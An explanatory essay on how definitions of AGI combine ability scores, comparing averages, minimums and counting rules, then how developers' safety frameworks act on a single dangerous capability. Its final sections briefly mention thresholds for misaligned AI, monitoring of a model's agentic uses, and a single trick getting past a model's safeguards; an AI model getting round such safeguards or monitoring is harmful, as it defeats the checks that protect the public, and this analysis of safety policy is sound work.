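| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage (retaining new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 40 | 40 |
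| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is compensatory, but the scoring within each ability mixes several rules. A system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, which is a counting rule. It gets marks for visual reasoning only if it is proficient at every type of task, which is a conjunctive rule. It gets four points for avoiding invented facts if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a factual test, and no points if it invents answers to 6%.

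In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not be true of AI systems. They weighted all abilities equally because they don't know which matter most, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 50% if the three memory abilities counted double, and 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double instead.

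Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total. A system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but that comparison fits a minimum much better than an average.

Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the scheme still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 table. AI has improved a lot since then. On a single capability index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, with six other record-setting models in between. We can't tell from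 that index which of the ten abilities improved. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 when it ran inside an agent program, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. GPT-5's profile is therefore useful as a worked example but doesn't describe current AI.

### The same profile under other rules

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
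|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 25 | 50 |
| Mean | 27 | 57 |
| Maximum | 80 | 100 |
| Abilities with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities, but the minimum shows no progress. The maximum would put GPT-5 at the human level because the model can read, write and do mathematics. The median is close to the mean here, but it ignores how bad the worst scores are, so GPT-5 would still get 50 if its memory storage score rose from 0 to 30.

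The minimum also depends on how finely the testers divide the abilities. In seven of the ten abilities, GPT-5 scored zero on at least one component. For example, its 70 for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. A minimum over the components would be zero for all seven. Dividing the abilities more finely doesn't change the mean, as long as each ability's components together keep that ability's weight.

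### A stricter score

Fourati objects that an average lets exceptional ability in one area hide a complete failure in another. He argues that human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory. A general system should therefore be competent at everything essential. His score takes the power mean at every exponent from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the ordinary average) and averages the results. Working from a total of 58% for GPT-5, he reports:

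| Model | Exponent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's published total is 57%, but the same method gives it about 23%. The zero for memory storage causes most of the drop. The power mean averages about 45% over the positive exponents and only about 1% over the negative ones, so using only exponents from 0 to 1 would have nearly doubled the final score.

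That zero enters the calculation as Fourati's tiny floor, which is one millionth of full marks here. Other floors give different results for GPT-5:

| Floor, as a share of full marks | Geometric mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.000000001 | 8% | 22% |

Averaging over exponents helps, since the score hardly changes between the two smallest floors, while the geometric mean halves. But a floor of 0.05 is at least as defensible as one millionth, because the scheme awards only whole points, each worth a tenth of an ability, so a system with a little long-term memory can still get zero. The data don't show whether GPT-5's memory was a millionth or a twentieth of a person's, yet raising the floor from one to the other raises the score from 23% to 44%.

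The list of abilities matters just as much. In an earlier list, Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, counted long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. If testers merged the two in GPT-5's profile and averaged their scores, a single 20% would replace the 0% and 40%. The mean of the nine remaining abilities would be 61%, up from 57%. Fourati's score would rise from 23% to about 54%, even though GPT-5's memory would be no better.

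His score can also produce odd rankings. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage, much like the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, gets about 38%. A system with 40% on all ten abilities gets 40% and ranks higher. With a floor of 0.01, the first system gets about 56% and the order reverses. One could reasonably rank either system higher, but the ranking shouldn't depend on a constant meant to avoid dividing by zero.

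Fourati also cites results from other tests as evidence. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its score of about 6% on a hard reasoning test. But these percentages measure different things. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved, and it could have been much higher or lower if the designers had picked easier or harder puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat puzzles of this kind as a test of one ability, on-the-spot reasoning, on which GPT-5 scored 70%.

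The match also didn't last, because newer models have passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Under Fourati's method, a model with no long-term memory storage could score no more than about 38%, even if it solved every one of those puzzles.

His basic complaint is still reasonable, since a score of 57% doesn't show that an entire ability is missing. He also acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside his own score. But a reader learns more about the missing ability from the line "memory storage: 0" than from either total.

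### Where the two scores agree

No ability can score above 100%, so a system gets a mean of 100% only if it has full marks on all ten. The same is true of every power mean, and therefore of Fourati's score. Since Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI at 100%, their definition is a conjunctive rule with a cutoff of 100% on every ability. Only their measure of progress towards AGI is compensatory. (Within an ability, some compensation remains: a system that knows no chemistry can still get full marks for science.)

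The two sides therefore agree about which systems are AGI but disagree about how far the others are from it. They disagree mostly when a system scores near zero on some ability. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 50 on the tenth gets 95% under the mean and about 93% under Fourati's score.

A cutoff of 100% is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. For full marks on spotting patterns, a system must reach the 90th percentile of a human population. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they mean a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a college degree. People's scores normally vary across abilities, so many educated adults would fall short of 100% on at least one.

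Measurement error makes the rule even harsher. If a system had all ten abilities and testers independently recognised each with probability 0.95, they would give it full marks on all ten only 60% of the time. Anyone applying the definition might therefore accept a total of 90% or 95%. The choice of rule would then affect the verdict too, because a system with no long-term memory could still average 90%.

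The choice of rule already affects forecasts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years apart. If scores kept rising at the same rate, the mean would reach 100% about three and a half years after GPT-5, and Fourati's score would take about eleven years. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because the scores don't measure how hard the remaining problems are. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30 on memory storage. The mean rises only from 57% to 60%, while his score rises from 23% to about 54%. A single invention that improved memory storage this much could raise his score by more than four years' worth of forecast progress, but researchers could also spend all eleven years without finding it.

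### Do AI abilities correlate as human ones do?

An IQ total works even for people with uneven scores, partly because all parts of the test reflect something in common. Scores on AI benchmarks also rise and fall together, if anything more strongly. The best-known evidence comes from Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that they found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests across 591 models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that a single general factor, a statistical summary of what the tests share, accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The usual figure for people is 40% to 50%.

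Later work mostly agrees. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. By the formula given earlier for IQ tests, an average of 12 tests that correlate with one another at 0.73 would correlate at about 0.98 with whatever single ability they share. An average of such benchmarks can therefore reliably rank a wide range of models. But the factors found depend on which models and tests are included, and *One Capability or Many?* also cites a study that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

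Scores on different AI benchmarks are correlated partly because developers try to improve on all fronts, so later models tend to do better on every benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected benchmark scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. All 28 correlations that he could calculate between pairs of benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed the upward trend over time, it still accounted for 77%.

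Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising in areas such as code or long chains of reasoning. But each period includes only seven models, and a statistical check found no reliable second factor. The fall is a reason to repeat the analysis with current models, but it doesn't prove that the general factor is disappearing.

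The defence of a total IQ score still doesn't carry over to the AGI score. One reason is that most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, not whether a model remembers last week's conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, and a score that doesn't vary can't correlate with other scores. The Wechsler test for adults also has no index for retaining new information over several days, so a person with severe amnesia might get a normal total, which wouldn't show that their memory worked.

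The other reason is that a correlation across models doesn't show how abilities are connected within one model. Newer cars tend to have better brakes and better radios, so the two correlate across cars, but removing the radio doesn't affect the brakes. Larger AI models trained on more data may likewise do better at both law and coding without either ability supporting the other. *One Capability or Many?* reports that the general factor correlates at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the values set in training. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a statistical link between a test and a factor is not evidence of "an internal mechanism".

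This also weakens one of Fourati's arguments. He takes the positive correlations among human abilities as a sign that the abilities reinforce each other, and concludes that a score should penalise imbalance. Psychologists use the same correlations to defend a total that lets strengths offset weaknesses. Correlations alone can't show which view is right. To find out whether one ability limits another, researchers would have to change one ability within a single system, for example by switching off a model's access to earlier text, and see what else gets worse.

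Tests designed for people also may not measure the same thing in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of research validating these tests on people can't settle this question. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human questionnaires and then by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result may not apply to a memory test, but it's a good reason to check what such a test measures in machines.

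Ilić and Gignac cite a proposal to define AGI by the correlations between test scores rather than by a level of ability. That would return the word "general" to its meaning in psychology. But the correlations are calculated across a whole population of models and could be very high even if all the models were weak, so they can't show whether any particular system is general.

### When one ability stands in for another

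In a total score, strong mathematics can make up for missing memory, although mathematical ability won't help a system recall a client's name. But sometimes one ability does substitute for another. A model that can't store new memories may keep months of correspondence in its context, the text it can consult while answering, and look up the name there. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. In these cases the compensation happens inside the system, regardless of how the scores are added up.

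Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Processing a very long context takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the approach eventually fails on tasks that require experience accumulated over days or weeks. Search retrieves documents but doesn't give a system a growing record of its own experiences.

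Their testing rules exclude most of these workarounds. In one memory test, a system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Testers must ask the questions in a new session with external tools disabled. Todd estimates that current models can hold about a week's worth of experience in context, so the story might well still be there if the test used a single session. But Hendrycks and colleagues leave search on for questions about current affairs, such as who the president is.

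Krakauer argues the opposite, that testing a model without its usual tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Much of what people can do depends on writing, libraries and other inventions, and a model with a code interpreter and a browser is a different system from the same model without them. He concludes that tests of people should allow their usual tools too.

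Each side is right about a different question. The notes should be taken away to test whether the model itself can learn, as an examiner would do with a person, but left in place when deciding whether to give it a job. Like a pilot's glasses, the notes are good enough if they work over the whole range the job requires. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Such a module would count as part of the system, while a file of notes apparently would not, even if an employer saw no difference in the results.

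Testers can answer the employer's question directly by running the same memory tests with the workaround switched on, after two days, a week and three months, and recording the cost each time. If the system passes, its memory score rises, and so does its result under any rule, including the minimum. If it passes after two days but fails after three months, the workaround makes up for missing memory only in short jobs. Publishing the results with and without tools side by side would show how much of a system's breadth comes from the model and how much from the tools.

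## What does "better than most people at most tasks" require?

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues requires full marks on all ten of its abilities. Several other well-known definitions of AGI require a system only to match or beat people at "most" tasks, which makes them counting rules. These definitions are usually clear about how good a system must be at each task but vague about how many it must pass.

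### The operative words

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance, which is how a system compares with people on a task, has five levels, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT was an "Emerging AGI" in 2023, because it matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

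OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define the term.

Two Google DeepMind papers also compare AI with people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the human median on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and a large sample of adults. It doesn't set a pass mark for AGI, but it describes what it would mean for a system to be above the median, or at the 99th percentile,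 in all ten.

| Standard | Compared with | How good | On how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | adults who have the skill | 50th percentile | "most cognitive tasks" |
| Expert AGI | the same | 90th percentile | the same |
| Exceptional AGI | the same | 99th percentile | the same |
| Superhuman AGI, or ASI | all humans | better than everyone | the same |
| AGI (OpenAI) | "humans" | "outperform" | "most economically valuable work" |
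| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | people today | median | most cognitive tasks |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | large groups of experts | better | "virtually all tasks and domains" |
| Strongest profile (Burnell and colleagues) | adults with at least a secondary education | 99th percentile | all ten faculties |

People can disagree about even the clearer half of these definitions. Morris and colleagues think the charter's definition best matches their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. Someone else could read "outperform humans" as beating the median person, which is far easier.

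### Two cutoffs

Economists who measure poverty have a similar problem, because a household can lack clean water but have enough food and schooling. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed a method with two cutoffs. The first says how badly off a household must be on one indicator to count as deprived. The second, k, says how much deprivation makes the household poor:

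poor if w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ ≥ k

Here dⱼ is 1 if the household is deprived on indicator j and 0 if it isn't, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. If k is no higher than the smallest weight, a household with any single deprivation counts as poor. If k is 1, only households deprived on every indicator count as poor.

The United Nations' global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses ten indicators and sets the cutoff k at one third. A household with an undernourished member and a child out of school counts as poor, because those two deprivations are worth one sixth each. A household that lacks only electricity and clean water doesn't count as poor, because those are worth one eighteenth each.

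The method works for AI if testers count successes instead of deprivations. Let aⱼ be 1 if the system reaches the performance cutoff on task j and 0 otherwise. The system is general if

w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ ≥ k

A very low k gives the disjunctive rule, k = 1 gives the conjunctive rule, and "most" is any k above one half. (This is the sharp reading of "most". Ordered weighted averages can express a more gradual one.)

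A counting rule ignores how far a system is above or below the cutoff on each task. If the cutoff is the median, a system at the 49th percentile on all ten tasks passes none of them, while a system at the 51st percentile on six tasks and useless at the other four passes most of them.

Morris and colleagues give the first cutoff as a percentile but are less consistent about the second, the share of tasks. They write "most" in one place and "the majority" of a benchmark in another. They also expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. Yet they say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't AGI. Taken literally, that is the "all" rule. A system that passes 60 of 100 tasks would be AGI by the first two descriptions but not by the others. They leave for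 later research the exact share and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treated generality as either present or absent. Using five degrees makes any single arbitrary cutoff matter less, but it requires several cutoffs.

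Some people state how many tasks are enough. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage that has ten very different tasks and treats success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, a standard that others can check and dispute. But Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang gave no definition or threshold when he said "AGI has arrived" in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Neither did OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who also thought "we're there".

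### Splitting a task

The count also depends on how the testers divide the work into tasks. Suppose a system passes 6 of 10 tasks, which is most of them, and one of the four it fails is planning a large event. If the testers split that task into choosing a venue, drawing up a budget and scheduling the staff, and the system fails all three, the same system now passes 6 of 12 tasks, which is only half. If they instead split one of the passed tasks into three, and the system passes every part, it passes 8 of 12.

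Adding tasks has a similar effect. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. This helps stop developers from training for a fixed list, but testers tend to look for things a system can't do. If a system passes 90 of 100 tasks and testers add 30 that they chose because it fails them, its pass rate drops from 90% to 69%.

The framework from Burnell and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate abilities cleanly. Two of its ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others, so a system that reasons badly may be marked down twice, once for reasoning and again for a faculty that includes it. They also accept that learning and memory may be difficult to test separately.

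The poverty index handles splitting by weighting broad categories first. Living standards have six indicators and health has two, but each category carries a third of the total weight. In the event-planning example, each of the ten original tasks would have a weight of 0.1. The three new parts would share the 0.1 of the task they came from, so the system would stay at 0.6. The testers would still have to agree on the weights, but nobody could change the result just by rewriting the list.

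Economic value, the measure in OpenAI's charter, is a natural way to weight tasks, because splitting a job into three also splits its value. But these weights change with prices. Suppose AI outperforms people at work that accounts for $60 of every $100 spent on work. If competition cuts the price of that work by three quarters and people buy the same amount of it, it accounts for $15 of every $55, or 27%. The AI would no longer outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, although it hadn't become any worse. Using the prices of a fixed year would prevent this, but it wouldn't answer another objection from Morris and colleagues, that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic ones, may have no well-defined economic value.

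In theory, one could avoid choosing a list of tasks. Genewein and colleagues base their informal definitions on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. The score is compensatory, unlike the counting rule they state in words. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and they use it only to explain what an ever wider range of tasks would mean.

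### Better than whom?

Suppose 1% of a country's adults can translate from Japanese, and a system translates better than 10% of those people. It is better than 99.1% of all adults, at the 10th percentile of adults with the skill, and far behind the best translator. The system would meet the Exceptional standard if it were compared with all adults, but the actual rule compares it only with people who have the skill, so it doesn't meet even the Competent standard.

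That choice is sensible for a single task, since beating people who have never studied Japanese proves little. Across many tasks, however, it sets a standard that no person meets. If a list has 100 specialised tasks and each person is trained in two or three, nobody can reach the skilled median on most of the list. A Competent AGI would therefore be as skilled as an ordinary professional, but in far more fields than any one person. Burnell and colleagues instead compare a system with the same sample of adults on every faculty, so one person could in principle be above the median in all ten.

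The comparison group can also be narrower than it looks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The baseline is the median of the players who finished the level, so it's harder to beat than a median over everyone who tried. The levels also all belong to one kind of test, so the result is good evidence of skill at learning new games but much weaker evidence of breadth. AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

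The strictest standards require a system to beat the best person, or the best team, at each task. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology makes people more capable, which raises the standard over time. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first and letting it do the work. To prevent this, they imagine a comparison group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Everyday comparisons may instead need to allow people current technology. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace.

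### How many people would pass?

Requiring a system to reach the human median in everything is stricter than it sounds. If ten abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten, because the chance of being above it in each is one-half.

People's abilities are correlated, which makes being above the median on all ten less rare. In the simplified model used earlier for IQ, a person's score on ability i depends on a common part G and a specific part eᵢ. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the two parts vary equally. The person is above the median on ability i when G + eᵢ is above zero, that is, when eᵢ is greater than −G. The eleven numbers −G, e₁, …, e₁₀ are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution, so −G is equally likely to have any rank among them. The person is above the median on all ten abilities only if −G is the lowest, which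 happens for 1 person in 11.

The same argument gives the share of people who would pass any counting rule, because every number of successes from zero to ten is equally likely.

| Above the median in | Share of people, independent abilities | Share of people, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of ten | 99.9% | 91% |
| at least six | 38% | 45% |
| at least eight | 5% | 27% |
| at least nine | 1% | 18% |
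| all ten | 0.1% | 9% |

If we assume, realistically, that abilities are correlated, an "all" rule set at the human median excludes about nine people in ten, and a "most" rule excludes just over half. At the 99th percentile, only about 1 person in 100,000 would pass the "all" rule. Anyone who uses such a rule to decide whether an AI system is as general as a person should accept that most people would fail it.

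Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50%" of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system just above the median in every faculty outperforms a person in all ten only if that person is below the median in all ten, which again describes 1 person in 11. Their description of the 99th-percentile profile as matching almost anyone in every faculty is more accurate. Such a system would match or beat about 93% of people in all ten faculties at once, or 90% if the faculties were independent.

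### A lower minimum

Defenders of a conjunctive rule can reply that the cutoff doesn't have to be the median. A low minimum would allow ordinary unevenness but still fail a system that lacks an ability.

| Minimum on each of ten abilities | Share of people who pass, independent | Share of people who pass, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 9% |
| 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
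| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |
| 1st percentile | 90% | 93% |

If the minimum is set at the 1st percentile, more than nine in ten people pass in the correlated case, while GPT-5, which couldn't retain new information at all, would have failed. This minimum seems closer to what people mean when they say a general system shouldn't have a severe gap in its abilities. It also fits the remark by Morris and colleagues about tasks that people can typically do. Testers could combine it with a count by requiring a system to reach the 1st percentile on every task and the median on most.

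A low minimum is hard to measure, however. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten fall below the 1st percentile, and some of them may have been tired or misread the instructions. The minimum also has to apply only to abilities that generality requires. A blind person can score zero on a test of visual perception without lacking general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues say that an AI system may not need every sense to behave intelligently either. So even a very low minimum requires a list of essential abilities, and people can disagree about that list.

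### Four tests for a "weakly general" system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, put a conjunctive definition to the users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. A single system has to pass four tests:

- **Conversation:** do well enough in a typed Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person, to win the Loebner Silver Prize.
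- **Language:** score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- **Mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
- **Games:** learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

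The system also has to be unified. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for instance, so a developer can't pass by bundling four specialised programs. AGI Society applies the same principle to GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't credit Astra with coming up with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because a stronger internal model produced the solution and Astra then formalized and checked it.

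A system meets a conjunctive definition only when it passes every test, and here the last remaining test was the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argued that the question had been settled in spirit since 2020, the year of the language model GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57, and that the game was keeping it open. According to Blockchain News, Mollick also pointed out in February 2026 that models had already met the other milestones.

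The forecasts moved later even as AI improved. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was May 2, 2027. At the end of October 2025, the question was still open and the median was October 17, 2027.

The delay partly reflected a weakness in the models. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to complete a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. Learning such a game quickly takes exploration and planning, and language models trained mainly on text had little practice at either. But the delay also partly reflected a lack of testing, because developers had little commercial reason to test their models on a game from 1984.

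Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current system might well succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the game also demands quick reactions. The Loebner competition, which the conversation test relies on, last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to decide what counts as an equivalent. If the definition had required any three of the four tests, it would have depended less on one old game, but a system could then have passed without showing that it could learn a new game.

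## Why do AI safety rules act on a single dangerous ability?

A system that falls short of AGI because it can't learn an Atari game could still help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. AI developers therefore judge danger by a largely disjunctive rule in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on when a model needs extra protection. If a model reaches the capability threshold for dangerous abilities in any one area, such as biology, cybersecurity or AI research, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, however weak the model is elsewhere. Most developers' policies contain these thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the testing group METR.

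### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It gave each category a rating before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every rating after safeguards was high or lower.

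*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a model's score was its highest risk level in any category. OpenAI's document doesn't spell out that formula, but its rules have the same effect, because a high rating in any one category blocks deployment until safeguards bring it down to medium. In one line:

deploy only if max(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄) ≤ medium

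where cᵢ is the rating in category i after safeguards. An average would give different answers. Count low as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and critical as 3. A model that is high in one category and low in the other three averages 0.5, while a model that is medium in all four averages 1. The first looks safer on average, but it is the only one that OpenAI's rule blocks.

Under this rule, a dangerous ability in any one category is enough to stop a release. The test for danger is therefore disjunctive, while permission to release is conjunctive because it requires every category to be clear. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different areas may not improve at the same rate, and that waiting for all of them to rise together would be less safe. Separate categories also let it design safeguards for one area, which reduces the need for broader and more disruptive measures.

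### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these rules, dropping the four-step scale but keeping the principle that one area is enough to trigger action. The table compares it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Areas with thresholds | What reaching one threshold leads to |
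|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (version 2) | biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | the protections Anthropic has planned for that threshold |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | a review of the remaining risk before outside release, and security for the model's weights |

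The type of safeguard depends on the area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, notes that a High rating in biology triggers security controls and protection against misuse, while only a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself pursues harmful aims. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

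In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Because of this one possible ability, OpenAI restricted Astra's network and tool access, paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses.

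Anthropic's current policy is less binding than its first one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

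A model's weakness in one area doesn't offset a dangerous ability in another, but a competitor's weak safeguards sometimes can. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether equally capable models with fewer protections are already available, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lets the company adjust its requirements in such a case, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

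### One model under two names

In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards in those areas.

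The safeguards cover only the subjects where the model is dangerous. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and let Fable answer the rest. A historian or an accountant could still use nearly all of Fable's abilities.

The ratings behind such a release are also separate. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September version, the company judged that the model had reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model was still well below the company's human researchers. The company did not average these results. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy covers cybersecurity, but the company also tested for that ability and restricted it.

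### Fault trees

Engineers use a fault tree to show how failures could combine to cause an accident. The accident is at the top, and the branches below it join at gates. At an "or" gate, any one branch is enough to cause the event above, while at an "and" gate, all of them must occur. For a dangerous AI model, the routes to harm join at an "or" gate, because one route is enough. The steps within a route join at an "and" gate, because that route leads to harm only if every step succeeds.

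If the events are independent, the probabilities are:

- "or": 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)
- "and": p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five routes with a 2% chance each therefore give a total chance of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Suppose one of them has three steps that succeed with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 2%. If a new model raises one of the 20% steps to 80%, that route's chance rises to 8% and the total to 15.1%. If the model is useless for the other four routes, they stay at 2% each, so its weaknesses there don't offset the risk it has added.

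A narrow safeguard can work because the steps in a route are joined by "and" gates. If the safeguard lowers the chance of success at the step that the model made easier back to 20%, the chance for the whole route returns to 2%, even though the model is as capable as before. But the developer needs a safeguard on every route that the model makes easier, because a single unprotected one keeps the total chance high.

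Real routes are rarely independent, because one trick that gets past a model's safeguards might open several of them. However the routes depend on each other, the probability that at least one works lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. For the original five routes, that is between 2% and 10%.

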